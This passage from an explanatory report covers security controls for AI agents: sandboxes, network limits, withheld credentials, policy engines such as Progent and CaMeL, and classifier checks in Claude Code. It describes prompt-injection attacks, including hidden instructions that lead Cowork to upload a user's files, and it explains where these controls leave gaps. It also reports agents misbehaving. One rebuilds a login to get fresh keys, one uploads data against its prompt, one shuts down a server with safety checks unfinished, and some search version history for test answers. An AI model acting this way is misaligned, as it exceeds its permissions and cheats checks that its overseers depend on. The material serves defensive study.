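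Restricting access was elimination for everyone outside the 150 organizations, because people cannot get help from a model they cannot access. The hazard remained within those organizations, where safety depended on how well Anthropic had chosen them and how carefully they used the model.

The complete restriction on public access lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a successor in two versions that share the same underlying model. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. The public received Fable 5, which passed questions on certain topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests.

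Passing a question to a weaker model is a substitution, but it happens only when a classifier flags the question as risky. The stronger model still answers any risky question the classifier misses. The public release therefore replaced a restriction that did not depend on any model's judgment with one that does.

By November 10, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic said its safeguards were as robust. Organizations could apply for Mythos through verification programs. Business customers outside those programs could also use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they get fixed. This resembles replacing a shell with a narrow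 function, because these customers can use the strong model only for a specific purpose.

OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, Axios reported. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported that OpenAI released the model in September 2026 with a warning about its skill at breaking into computer systems, a month after pausing it over safety concerns. In August, Moon (2026) described the two tiers of Daybreak, OpenAI's existing program for security professionals, in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

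On November 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model for selected customers in the higher tier, Daybreak Red. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), it completed 95% of the tasks in one test of attacks on remote systems, while Astra with the permissions of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, refused all of them. Astra's refusals do not show that it lacks the ability. Customers without access to GPT-6 Cyber cannot use that model's abilities, whereas Astra's are restricted by trained behavior and other safeguards.

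Withholding a model also affects people who would use it well. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A company can eliminate a hazard only from its own product. The further the withheld model is ahead of anything attackers can download, the weaker the researchers' complaint is.

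### New hazards and returning abilities

Substitutes can bring their own hazards, as carbon tetrachloride did in industry. A weaker model may be incapable of elaborate fraud, but Anthropic finds that less capable models are more likely to misread a situation and make obvious errors. For the shop, that could mean refunding the wrong order. More capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, so the safer choice depends on whether mistakes or workarounds pose the greater risk to the shop.

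Giving the agent a nightly copy of the database protects the live records, but the agent may tell a customer that his parcel is still in the warehouse when it left that morning. The copy is also a second place from which someone can steal names and addresses.

An agent can regain a removed ability through another tool. If the developer deletes the refund function but leaves the agent a shell and the payment service's key, the agent can write its own command to issue a refund. An agent can also recover deleted data. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's version history to find the answers to a coding test, so deleting an answer from the current files may not be enough.

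Anthropic encountered a harder case in Claude Cowork, which could send data only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needed to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The network limit worked as designed, but the approved address allowed file uploads as well as access to the model. Anthropic now rejects requests from inside Cowork that carry anyone else's key.

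A removed ability can return even if the shop changes nothing. A tool that runs on another company's servers can change after the shop has approved it. For example, a parcel-tracking service might add a function that issues compensation payments. Anthropic advises treating such tools as untrusted unless someone reviews them continually, and testing them on fake data first.

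## Sandboxes, network limits and withheld credentials

Suppose wholesale customers begin attaching spreadsheets of orders to their emails, and the shop wants its support agent to check the totals. The simplest method is to let the model write a short program for each spreadsheet and have the harness run it. This is more hazardous than the refund tool, because a program can do almost anything the computer account running it can do, including deleting the shop's files or sending them to a stranger. Removing the ability to run programs would mean giving up the feature, but the developer can instead isolate each program so that it can reach the spreadsheet and nothing else of value.

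### File and process limits

A program has to request access from the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. An operating-system sandbox gives the kernel extra rules for a particular program, for example that it may write only to one folder, and the kernel refuses any request that breaks them. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and Bubblewrap sets up similar limits on Linux.

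Like the harness's checks on tool calls, these limits work the same way regardless of why the model wrote the program, because the kernel receives only the program's request, such as to delete a file.

The limits also cover any programs that a sandboxed program starts, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox in Claude Code. The harness can't match this by itself. It can check a command before running it but can't control what the resulting program does, according to *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses.

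File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret file it can read, while an agent that can change any file could alter the system and regain network access. NVIDIA also wants the sandbox to protect configuration files, even those in the agent's own folder. Programs outside the sandbox may later run commands written in those files, and the sandbox would not restrict those commands.

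### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own files and list of running programs but shares a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program in the container take over the whole machine. gVisor, an open-source tool, reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the computer's kernel. A virtual machine goes further and runs a complete operating system with its own kernel, which the processor helps keep separate from the rest of the computer. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

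Sandboxes, network limits and withheld credentials can each stop a harmful program without any cooperation from the model. The program can escape only if the boundary software has a flaw or someone has misconfigured it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that capable models can find and exploit known weaknesses in badly configured containers.

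NVIDIA prefers virtual machines to gVisor, and gVisor to anything that shares the computer's kernel. It adds that the delay from a virtual machine is often small compared with the time the model takes to respond. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) agrees that containers are weaker than microVMs, but writes that it is less clear how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on which attacks the developer is worried about.

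The type of isolation does not settle how safe a product is. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products for running code written by AI. They checked 14 system features associated with known kinds of break-out. The gVisor product left 5 of them reachable and the container product 11. The three microVM products left 7, 11 and 12, so one of them did worse than the container on this measure. (A reachable feature is not necessarily one that an attacker could exploit.)

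The products' delays in adopting security fixes also ranged from none to more than 471 days, and the delay for one hosted service was unknown. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. For the shop, a regularly updated product may be better than one with a stronger design but an old, unpatched core.

### Network limits

A default-deny rule blocks every outgoing connection except those to destinations on a list. The list can be empty for the spreadsheet program, which only needs to add up numbers.

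Programs in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list. A program that tries to avoid the proxy gets no connection. Whether the proxy allows a connection depends only on the destination and the list.

Microsoft found that a default-deny network rule can be useful even when no attacker is involved. Its fault-investigating agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The agent's prompt prohibited this, but the network did not block the connection. The picture was a test image, but a customer's data could have left the company the same way. Microsoft later adopted a default-deny rule, so the agent can still attempt such an upload, but the connection fails.

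### Credentials outside the environment

A program can copy any password or key that it can read. Developers often pass keys to a program through environment variables, which are settings the program receives when it starts. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026), NVIDIA's red team accepts this practice where only a company's own code runs. It becomes unsafe when an agent can run commands in the same place, because one command can display every environment variable.

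Microsoft at first ran the harness, the model's programs and the credentials on one machine. During a test, the agent's short-lived GitHub key expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure from it, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new keys for later use. Again there was no attacker, and the agent was only trying to finish its task.

Microsoft concluded that a control within the agent's reach is unreliable, even if it is ordinary code. It summed this up as "The environment is the policy." The harness now runs separately from the programs the model writes. Each agent's programs run in their own microVM, which the agent fully controls and which shares no files with the harness.

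The programs still need to log in to other services. Microsoft gives them a placeholder instead of a real credential, and a proxy outside the microVM replaces it with the real one when the request leaves. Each placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. The agent cannot reveal the real credential under any instruction, because the credential never enters the microVM or the model's context. Anthropic uses a similar proxy for the web version of Claude Code. Before attaching the real credential to a code upload, for example, the proxy checks that the upload goes to the right branch of the project.

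The shop could use the same arrangement if a spreadsheet program had to look up an order. The program would send its request with a placeholder, which would be useless to anyone who stole it, and the proxy would add the database key only to that lookup.

Withholding credentials protects the agent's own credentials but not secrets that turn up in the data it reads. Microsoft's agent once found a customer's password in a code project, quoted it in a report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. This left the password in two more places that nobody would think to check when changing it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognizable secrets before they reach the model.

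### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it combines these layers in three products. It chose a different design for each, based partly on how well the typical user can judge what the agent is doing.

| Design | What the agent's programs can reach | Cost | Suitable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on Anthropic's servers (claude.ai) | Files in the current session, which the system then discards | Container start-up, no lasting workspace, no access to the user's own files | Anyone using a chat service |
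| Sandbox on the user's machine (Claude Code) | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, no network by default | Little delay, but the user has to understand commands when the harness asks for an exception | Software developers |
| Sealed virtual machine on the user's machine (Claude Cowork) | The folder the user selects, and a settings folder | Starting a whole virtual machine | Office workers who do not read commands |

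The temporary container uses gVisor. The code runs on Anthropic's servers, so the main task is to protect those servers and keep customers' data separate. The shop's spreadsheet feature fits this design best because each spreadsheet needs only one short session.

Claude Code is much less useful if it can't work on the developer's own files, so Anthropic accepted giving it wider access. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command, and Anthropic admits that a persuasive hidden instruction or a careless approval can lead this process to run a command without them. The user also has to turn the sandbox on, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents.

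Anthropic gave Cowork a boundary that always applies because it did not think office workers should have to judge whether a command is safe. The user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store, and the virtual machine receives a limited session key that the company can cancel separately.

At first, Cowork's whole agent, including the loop that calls the model, ran inside the virtual machine. No outside process could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working and could not report the problem. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. It says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the code's access to files and networks.

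Microsoft also put the harness outside the boundary, but did so to keep the model's programs from reading or altering it. This makes tampering harder, but it also gives the harness more power over the computer if something misleads it. The harness's code should therefore have no way to switch off the isolation at the model's request.

### Fewer approvals and more autonomy

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code asked the user for permission to write files, run commands or use the network. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from these requests. With the sandbox on, the harness doesn't ask before running a command that stays within the limits. In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84%.

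The 84% figure measures the reduction in permission prompts, not how much harm the sandbox prevented. Fewer prompts make people safer only if the sandbox blocks the harmful actions they would have refused when prompted, or if they read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Later results suggest that the missing prompts were not catching much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of prompts by August. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which researchers replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

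Anthropic has an interest in this result because it published the study to support a feature that replaces manual approval. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not have damaged their own projects, and real developers may be more careful. Even so, the drop over a session is a good reason to ask people for approval less often.

A tighter boundary allows an agent more autonomy because it limits the damage a mistake can do. Suppose an agent writes programs to process a shop's spreadsheets, and each program runs in a new container with no network access and one copy of the spreadsheet. The worst a program can do is produce a wrong total or ruin the copy, so no employee has to read it first. If the same program ran on the shop's main server, someone would need to check every line. The extra autonomy applies only inside the container, and an employee might still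 check the total before the shop sends an invoice based on it.

Many people who use coding agents do not run them in a sandbox. In an informal survey of 68 users by Prasakis, fewer than 40% did, and respondents found the available sandboxes awkward. He recruited mainly through his own contacts and his university, so the figure is only a rough indication. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new ability. Switching off permission checks is a common alternative. According to the company's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started that way.

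Sandboxing also varies among model developers. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes, while OpenAI requires isolation for work that runs code written by a model. The paper proposes that outside evaluators test these sandboxes by having capable models try to escape.

### What NVIDIA's testers found

NVIDIA's red team spent six months attacking agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. NVIDIA reports that the agents it managed to exploit usually shared four weaknesses:

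- the agent answered people who should not have been able to use it;
- its tools let it run arbitrary code;
- nothing restricted its outgoing connections;
- it could read passwords and keys as plain text.

A sandbox does not address the first and most common weakness. Some agents held one employee's credentials but took requests from anyone on the company network, so a colleague could use that employee's access by asking the agent. NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users and giving it no more access than the person making the request has.

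Network limits made the testers' work harder. Without a direct connection to the machine, they had to do everything by talking to the agent, which was slower and less reliable, and they had to start again whenever the agent began refusing. The limits did not always stop them, since some agents revealed keys in the chat. Blocking the network does not protect a secret from someone who can talk to the agent, so a developer also has to keep credentials out of the agent's environment.

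NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or what share had each weakness, so its findings do not show how common these weaknesses are. The company also develops OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends. Still, its testers attacked working systems, and their advice is similar to what Microsoft concluded from failures that involved no attacker.

### Approved destinations

A network rule usually approves a destination without checking what the agent sends there. This gap led to the Claude Cowork disclosure described earlier, in which files left through an approved address. Anthropic had thought of its list as a filter on addresses, but it now considers each entry a "capability grant", because approving an address lets the agent use every function there, including ones the developer has forgotten.

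Anthropic's later check on keys had to run inside the virtual machine, because only the virtual machine can identify which key belongs to the session. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer.

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) measured the effects of closing and reopening a network connection. They gave a coding agent small tasks, some of which required it to upload a report to an approved service. In the attack versions, the material the agent read contained hidden instructions, such as to include a secret in the report. The researchers counted a run as harmful if a server received the secret, the agent contacted an unapproved server, or a protected file changed. They checked the servers and files directly instead of relying on the controls' logs.

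| Controls | Attack runs with harm | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Check on each proposed action | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Strict sandbox without network access | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Sandbox and check, with approved uploads allowed | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for known secrets in each upload | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The strict sandbox blocked all observed harm, but only a third of the attacks worked even without controls. Of the 24 legitimate tasks, only the 12 that needed the network failed in the sandbox. In these tests, the sandbox did not interfere with offline work such as adding up a spreadsheet.

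Searching each upload for known secrets did not fully solve the problem, because the agent could send a secret in a slightly different form. Singh and Srinivasa also tried accepting only one fixed public message. In a small test, this blocked both attacks but also rejected both legitimate uploads, because they represented a line break differently. After the researchers allowed for such differences, both legitimate uploads went through and the attacks still failed.

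These were small tests with one model and tasks the researchers wrote themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to other agents. The result for approved uploads agrees with what happened in Cowork. A fixed message is practical only where the developer knows in advance what the agent should send, which rules it out for the support agent's replies to customers, since they are all different.

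### Gaps around the sandbox

Like Claude Code, some other agents have a sandbox that covers commands but not file tools. According to NVIDIA, many products also leave start-up scripts outside the sandbox. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) tested how much difference such gaps can make, using 74 attacks on coding agents. With only a list of permitted tools, 66 attacks succeeded. Adding a command sandbox like those in deployed agents reduced this to 56.

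Commey's own design puts the whole agent in a sandbox and sends every request through a separate program, which identifies the file or program the request would actually affect before deciding whether to allow it. Two attacks succeeded, both by hiding a secret in messages to an approved destination, and the system held another 14 for a person to review. It completed 43 of 46 legitimate operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows, which suggests that a few blocked steps can make a long task fail. Because Commey both chose the attacks and built the defense, other attackers would probably do better against it.

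Faults tend to appear in the parts a company builds itself. Anthropic reports that the standard components it used, such as gVisor and the virtual machine software, held up, while its own network proxy failed in the Cowork disclosure. Similarly, three flaws in new Claude Code code, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now waits for that agreement before processing the project's settings.

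People have attacked and repaired standard components for many more years than a company's new code, which is a good reason to prefer them. They can still fail. Prasakis notes that OpenAI's agents used a chain of flaws to escape a sandbox before breaking into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Isolation can also hide an agent from the people responsible for it. Many companies install security software that monitors the programs on each employee's computer. When business customers asked why theirs could not monitor activity inside Cowork, Anthropic explained that the isolation around Claude also kept the security software out. Administrators can collect Cowork's activity logs afterwards, but a theft might be over before anyone reads them.

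Sandboxes, network limits and withheld credentials don't protect the things an agent is supposed to change. Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent with write access to a project folder can still damage the code in it. In a more serious case at Microsoft, an agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a cloud server. After the third check, a logging service became unavailable. The agent recalled an earlier case in which shutting down had been safe, and shut the server down without finishing the checks. It had permission to do so and used a valid network route, so neither the network rules nor the credential limits would have stopped it. For now, Microsoft requires human approval for every change its agent makes to a live system and blocks deletions entirely.

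## Checks on single actions: fixed limits, policy engines and data-flow tracking

Whether Microsoft's agent should have shut down its server depended on which safety checks it had already completed. Software that reviews each proposed tool call before execution can take those checks into account.

### A limit in code

The simplest check compares a number with a fixed limit. The $50 limit described earlier applies to each refund separately, so it does not prevent a long series of small refunds. A cap of $200 on the whole session closes that gap:

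```
SESSION_LIMIT = 200.00
paid = 0.00                  # back to zero when a session starts

function issue_refund(order, amount):
    if amount <= 0 or paid + amount > SESSION_LIMIT:
        return "Refused: pass this case to an employee"
    paid = paid + amount
    payment_service.send(order, amount)
```

The model can request any amount, but the running total is in the harness, where the model's output cannot change it. After refunds of $40 and $120, a request for $50 fails because the total would reach $210. The function also rejects amounts of zero or less, since a "refund" of -$500 would lower the total and allow more refunds. It adds the amount before contacting the payment service, so a failed payment leaves the total too high, which may delay a customer's refund but doesn't cost the shop money.

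The developer also has to decide what counts as a session. If every incoming email starts a new one, an attacker who sends 100 emails can try for $200 each time, or $20,000 in all. The shop would then need a second cap, either per day or per customer account.

A cap limits the damage from a wrong refund, but it doesn't check whether a refund is correct. A customer who lies about a broken kettle still gets his $40, and one with a valid claim for $250 has to wait for an employee.

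### A policy engine

A policy engine lets the shop keep many conditions in one list of rules instead of writing them into each tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine that checks every tool call before it runs. It checks tool calls because their fixed form, a name and a list of arguments, makes them much easier to check than a page of the model's reasoning. The design also assumes that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, which is not true of every agent.

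A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. The support agent's rules might be:

- allow `get_order` if the customer number matches the verified account;
- allow `issue_refund` if the amount is $50 or less;
- forbid `issue_refund` if the order number starts with "G", the shop's code for gift cards.

The engine tests the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. If the shop forgets to write a rule, the agent will fail at some task but won't gain a new power. A blocked call can end the run, go to a person, or return an error message that the model can use to try something else.

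Fixed rules are harder to write for a general assistant, because the right rules depend on the task. Sending an email is fine if the user asked for one, but suspicious if they only asked for a summary of their inbox. Progent therefore has a language model write the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. The model then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

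In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed him. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the rule-writing model proposes rules for reading emails and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the engine blocks the attempt, but the agent still posts the summary.

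The hidden instruction might also mislead the rule-writing model into proposing a rule that allows the attack. To prevent this, Progent passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that uses logic to determine whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they wouldn't, Progent accepts the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the user chose in advance.

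### Progent's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office systems, and places an attacker's instructions in the data that its tools return. Researchers measure both the attack success rate and the share of tasks the agent completes, since an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

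With GPT-4o as the model, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi, He and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the rules. The initial rules alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything hostile.

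There is little evidence on how well these defenses work against attackers who adapt to them. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, found only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. It used a single attack template against Progent on AgentDojo, and Progent withstood the attack.

Progent's protection also depends on the quality of its rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantees hold only if the rules are correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. To compare Progent with its own system, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) needed hand-written policies for three agents that Progent's published rules did not cover.

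Progent checks tool calls but not text, so it would not check the support agent's final answer, which the harness emails without a tool call. The developer could turn sending a reply into a tool call, but a rule can check an address much more easily than whether a paragraph reveals someone else's order. Progent also relies on the user's request being honest. The person writing to the support agent may be the attacker, so the shop would have to base the rules on its own instructions and treat every customer email as untrusted.

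### Tracking where data came from

A policy rule can check the address in `send_email(to="anna@example.com")`, but the call is the same whether an employee typed the address or the model copied it from a hostile email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks where the address came from.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts. A planning model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. A reading model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

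Suppose the shop instructs the agent to find the order number and reply address in a new email, look up the order, and send its delivery status to that address. The planning model might write:

```
email   = read_email("newest")
order   = ask_reader("Which order is this about?", email)
address = ask_reader("Where should the reply go?", email)
status  = get_delivery_status(order)
send_email(to=address, body=status)
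```

The email asks about another customer's order. In white text, it also tells the agent to refund every order on the account and gives `eve@example.com` as the reply address.

1. The planning model writes the program before anyone opens the email, so the program contains no refund.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. The reading model processes the email. Even if it obeys the hidden instruction, it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as `order` or `address`. No money moves.
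4. The reading model returns Eve's address. The interpreter labels the address untrusted because it came from the email.
5. The interpreter looks up the order. It labels the delivery status as readable only by the shop and the customer who placed the order.
6. Before sending, the policy function finds that the address is untrusted and that Eve is not a permitted reader. It denies the call.

Separating the two models prevents the refund. The labels keep the delivery status from going to Eve, which separation alone would not have done because sending an email was part of the plan.

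*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) traces a similar email and explains why the label check would not work in an ordinary agent. If a single model read the email and wrote the tool calls, everything it wrote after reading the email would count as untrusted, so the check would block every reply. The paper also proves that, in its formal version of a system with label checks, changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value labeled trusted. The proof does not cover badly written policies or establish whether the customer's claim about the kettle is true.

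### What data-flow tracking costs

The policy that stops Eve would also stop a genuine customer who asks for a reply at his work address, because that address comes from an email too. To measure how often this kind of problem occurs, Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their extension of it, CaMeLoT, on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. A better planning model would probably reduce these failures. In another 17, both systems blocked the plan on security grounds even though nobody was attacking. These included 6 of the 16 banking tasks but none of the 20 travel tasks. One of CaMeLoT's example rules forbids a payment if the recipient or amount comes from untrusted text, which blocks payment of real bills as well as forged ones.

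The comparison did not include Haiku without a defense, so it doesn't show how many of the 97 tasks an unprotected agent would have completed. Its results also can't be compared directly with Progent's, because Progent's tests used a different model and included attacks.

CaMeL is also hard to add to an existing agent because it replaces the usual loop of tool calls and each tool needs its own policies. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of a comparison on another benchmark because adapting it would have meant replacing its core. *Agent-Sentry* did not run CaMeL on its full set of attacks because of the expense.

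CaMeL's policy function checks one call at a time, so it cannot easily express a rule about the order of steps, such as "complete all five safety checks before shutting down a server". CaMeLoT addresses this by searching every path the program could take before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of the problem and can write a new plan.

In a test with seven unsafe plans for a computer-security agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can express a wider range of rules, not that it stops more real attacks. A simpler solution might be enough for Microsoft's server. A few lines of code in the shutdown tool could count the completed checks and block the shutdown until there are five.

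### Correcting an action instead of blocking it

A check that can only block actions can prevent harm but still leave the customer without help. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, tested a software layer that can also revise an action or pass it to someone with more authority. Their agent negotiates prices for a seller. If it offers to sell at $85 when the seller's minimum is $90, the layer changes the offer to $90 and the negotiation continues.

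The main test consisted of 50 negotiations with difficult buyers. A language model wrote the buyers' profiles after the researchers had studied transcripts of real bargaining. Some buyers invented personal crises to push the price down, others asked for the seller's bank details, and others used prompt injection. The baseline was the same selling agent, running on GPT-5.4, with no check between its proposals and their execution.

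The unchecked agent reached a deal in 94% of negotiations, but it took at least one unsafe action in 88% of negotiations, and only 12% ended in a deal that broke no rule. With the control layer, unsafe actions fell to 0% and deals that broke no rule rose to 96%.

A separate run with 50 buyer profiles shows which parts of the layer made the difference.

| Setup | Negotiations with a violation | Deals that broke no rule |
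|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 6% |
| Rules in the prompt only | 98% | 2% |
| Check on the minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| Full checks that can only block | 0% | 60% |
| Full checks that can also correct | 0% | 94% |

Blocking removed the violations, but a third of negotiations reached a valid deal only when the layer could also correct offers.

The layer enforces much the same limits that the researchers used to count violations, which makes the 0% less surprising. Every negotiation also used the same minimum price and maximum buyer budget. The researchers did not test buyers who had worked out how the layer corrects prices and could hold out for exactly $90. They also did not report results for each type of buyer, so it is unclear whether the layer handles prompt injection as well as it handles low offers. The layer also reduced the seller's average profit score from 26.95 to 18.39.

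For the support agent, passing a case on is usually better than correcting it, because cutting a justified refund from $250 to $200 shortchanges the customer. Raising an offer from $85 to $90, by contrast, produces a price the seller can accept.

### When another model does the checking

Nobody can write a rule for every command a coding agent might need. Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a second model, a classifier, so it is partly an engineering control and partly an administrative one. The rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, and the classifier judges most of the rest.

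The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic left these out so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a file would not reach the classifier directly. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders only the flagged actions.

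| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass makes the product much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. The figures for harmless actions come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. Those for overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had asked for, come from only 52 real cases. A miss rate of 17% means about nine missed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

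In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (PR means pull request, a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

When overeager actions are rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless actions than overeager ones. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then 10,000 actions include 10 overeager ones. The classifier would stop about 8 of these but also block about 40 harmless actions, so around five out of six blocks would be mistakes. This is tolerable in Claude Code because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

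In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) found the same pattern with other models. Five models used as judges caught 93.0–98.5% of malicious tool calls caused by prompt injection or poisoned documents. But if only 1% of calls were attacks, fewer than a quarter of the alarms from the best locally run judge would be real. Ge used synthetic examples and attackers who did not adapt to the judge.

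Anthropic's later results are better. In the August study, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while human testers refused 13.6%. Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier, and after improvements the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This last result is only weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only about 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

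Ambiguous tasks may be much harder. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions in jobs such as deleting old branches of a project. The figure is weak evidence because the account is second-hand and another Claude model did much of the labeling. Still, only 160 of the 253 actions in the test reached the classifier.

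Willison distrusts AI-based defenses against prompt injection because they do not give the same answer every time. He prefers a sandbox that limits access to files and network connections by fixed rules. But he also found a gap in auto mode's fixed rules, because the default list let the agent install a project's listed software packages, which could include one that an attacker had tampered with.

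All three of the more complex checks can fail when the user is dishonest or deceived. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it, among routine steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that a check based on the user's intentions had nothing unusual to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Progent and CaMeL also treat the user's request as trusted. The $200 cap would apply no matter who made the request.

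### Coverage: which actions reach the check

Each of these checks can only stop an action that passes through it. The $200 cap is inside the refund function, so it has no effect on money that leaves by another route.

Toyoda and colleagues study this property, which they call coverage. They list 15 paths by which an agent's output can lead to an effect, and eight setups. One setup has no controls, and the others place controls in a gateway between the harness and its tools, inside the harness, or in the operating system's kernel.

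According to their analysis, five of the 15 paths escape the checks in every setup except the one in the kernel. Checks above the kernel run when the harness sends out a tool call, but on these paths the effect happens without a new call passing through the check. For example, the harness may approve a command that starts a program, and the program can keep working after the call has ended. Combining several controls above the kernel doesn't help, because none of them is on those paths.

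A control in the kernel could check at least 13 of the 15 paths, because programs use files and networks through the kernel. But it has less information about each action. It can detect which file a program opened but not which tool call or customer the file was for, so it could not enforce a rule such as "refund only this customer's orders".

Toyoda and colleagues then built all eight setups and replayed 15 fixed actions in each, using a separate kernel monitor to record what happened. The results above the kernel matched their analysis. However, the actions used only four of the 15 paths, and only one of the five that escape every control above the kernel, so the findings for the other 11 paths come only from the analysis.

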